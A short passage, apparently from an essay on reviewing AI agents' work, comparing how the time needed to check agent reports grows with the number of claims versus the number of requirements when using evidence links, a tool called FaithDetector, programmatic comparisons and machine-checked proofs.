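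Evidence links and FaithDetector make each claim faster to check, but the total time still grows with the number of claims. They would save the most time on long reports, and would save more if agents wrote claims that a program could check on its own.

With a full comparison like the one Rajiv built, a reviewer can check the same share of a longer run in almost the same time. Once someone has written the program, it can compare 50,000 notes with a table as thoroughly as 500. Machine-checked proofs have the same advantage. Both methods require a person to define a correct result in advance, and how long that takes depends on the number of separate requirements rather than the number of actions. For the agent that renames a field in 800 files, one requirement may be enough, that no file still uses the old name. A new loyalty scheme for a shop could need dozens, and writing them might take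 longer than reading the code.
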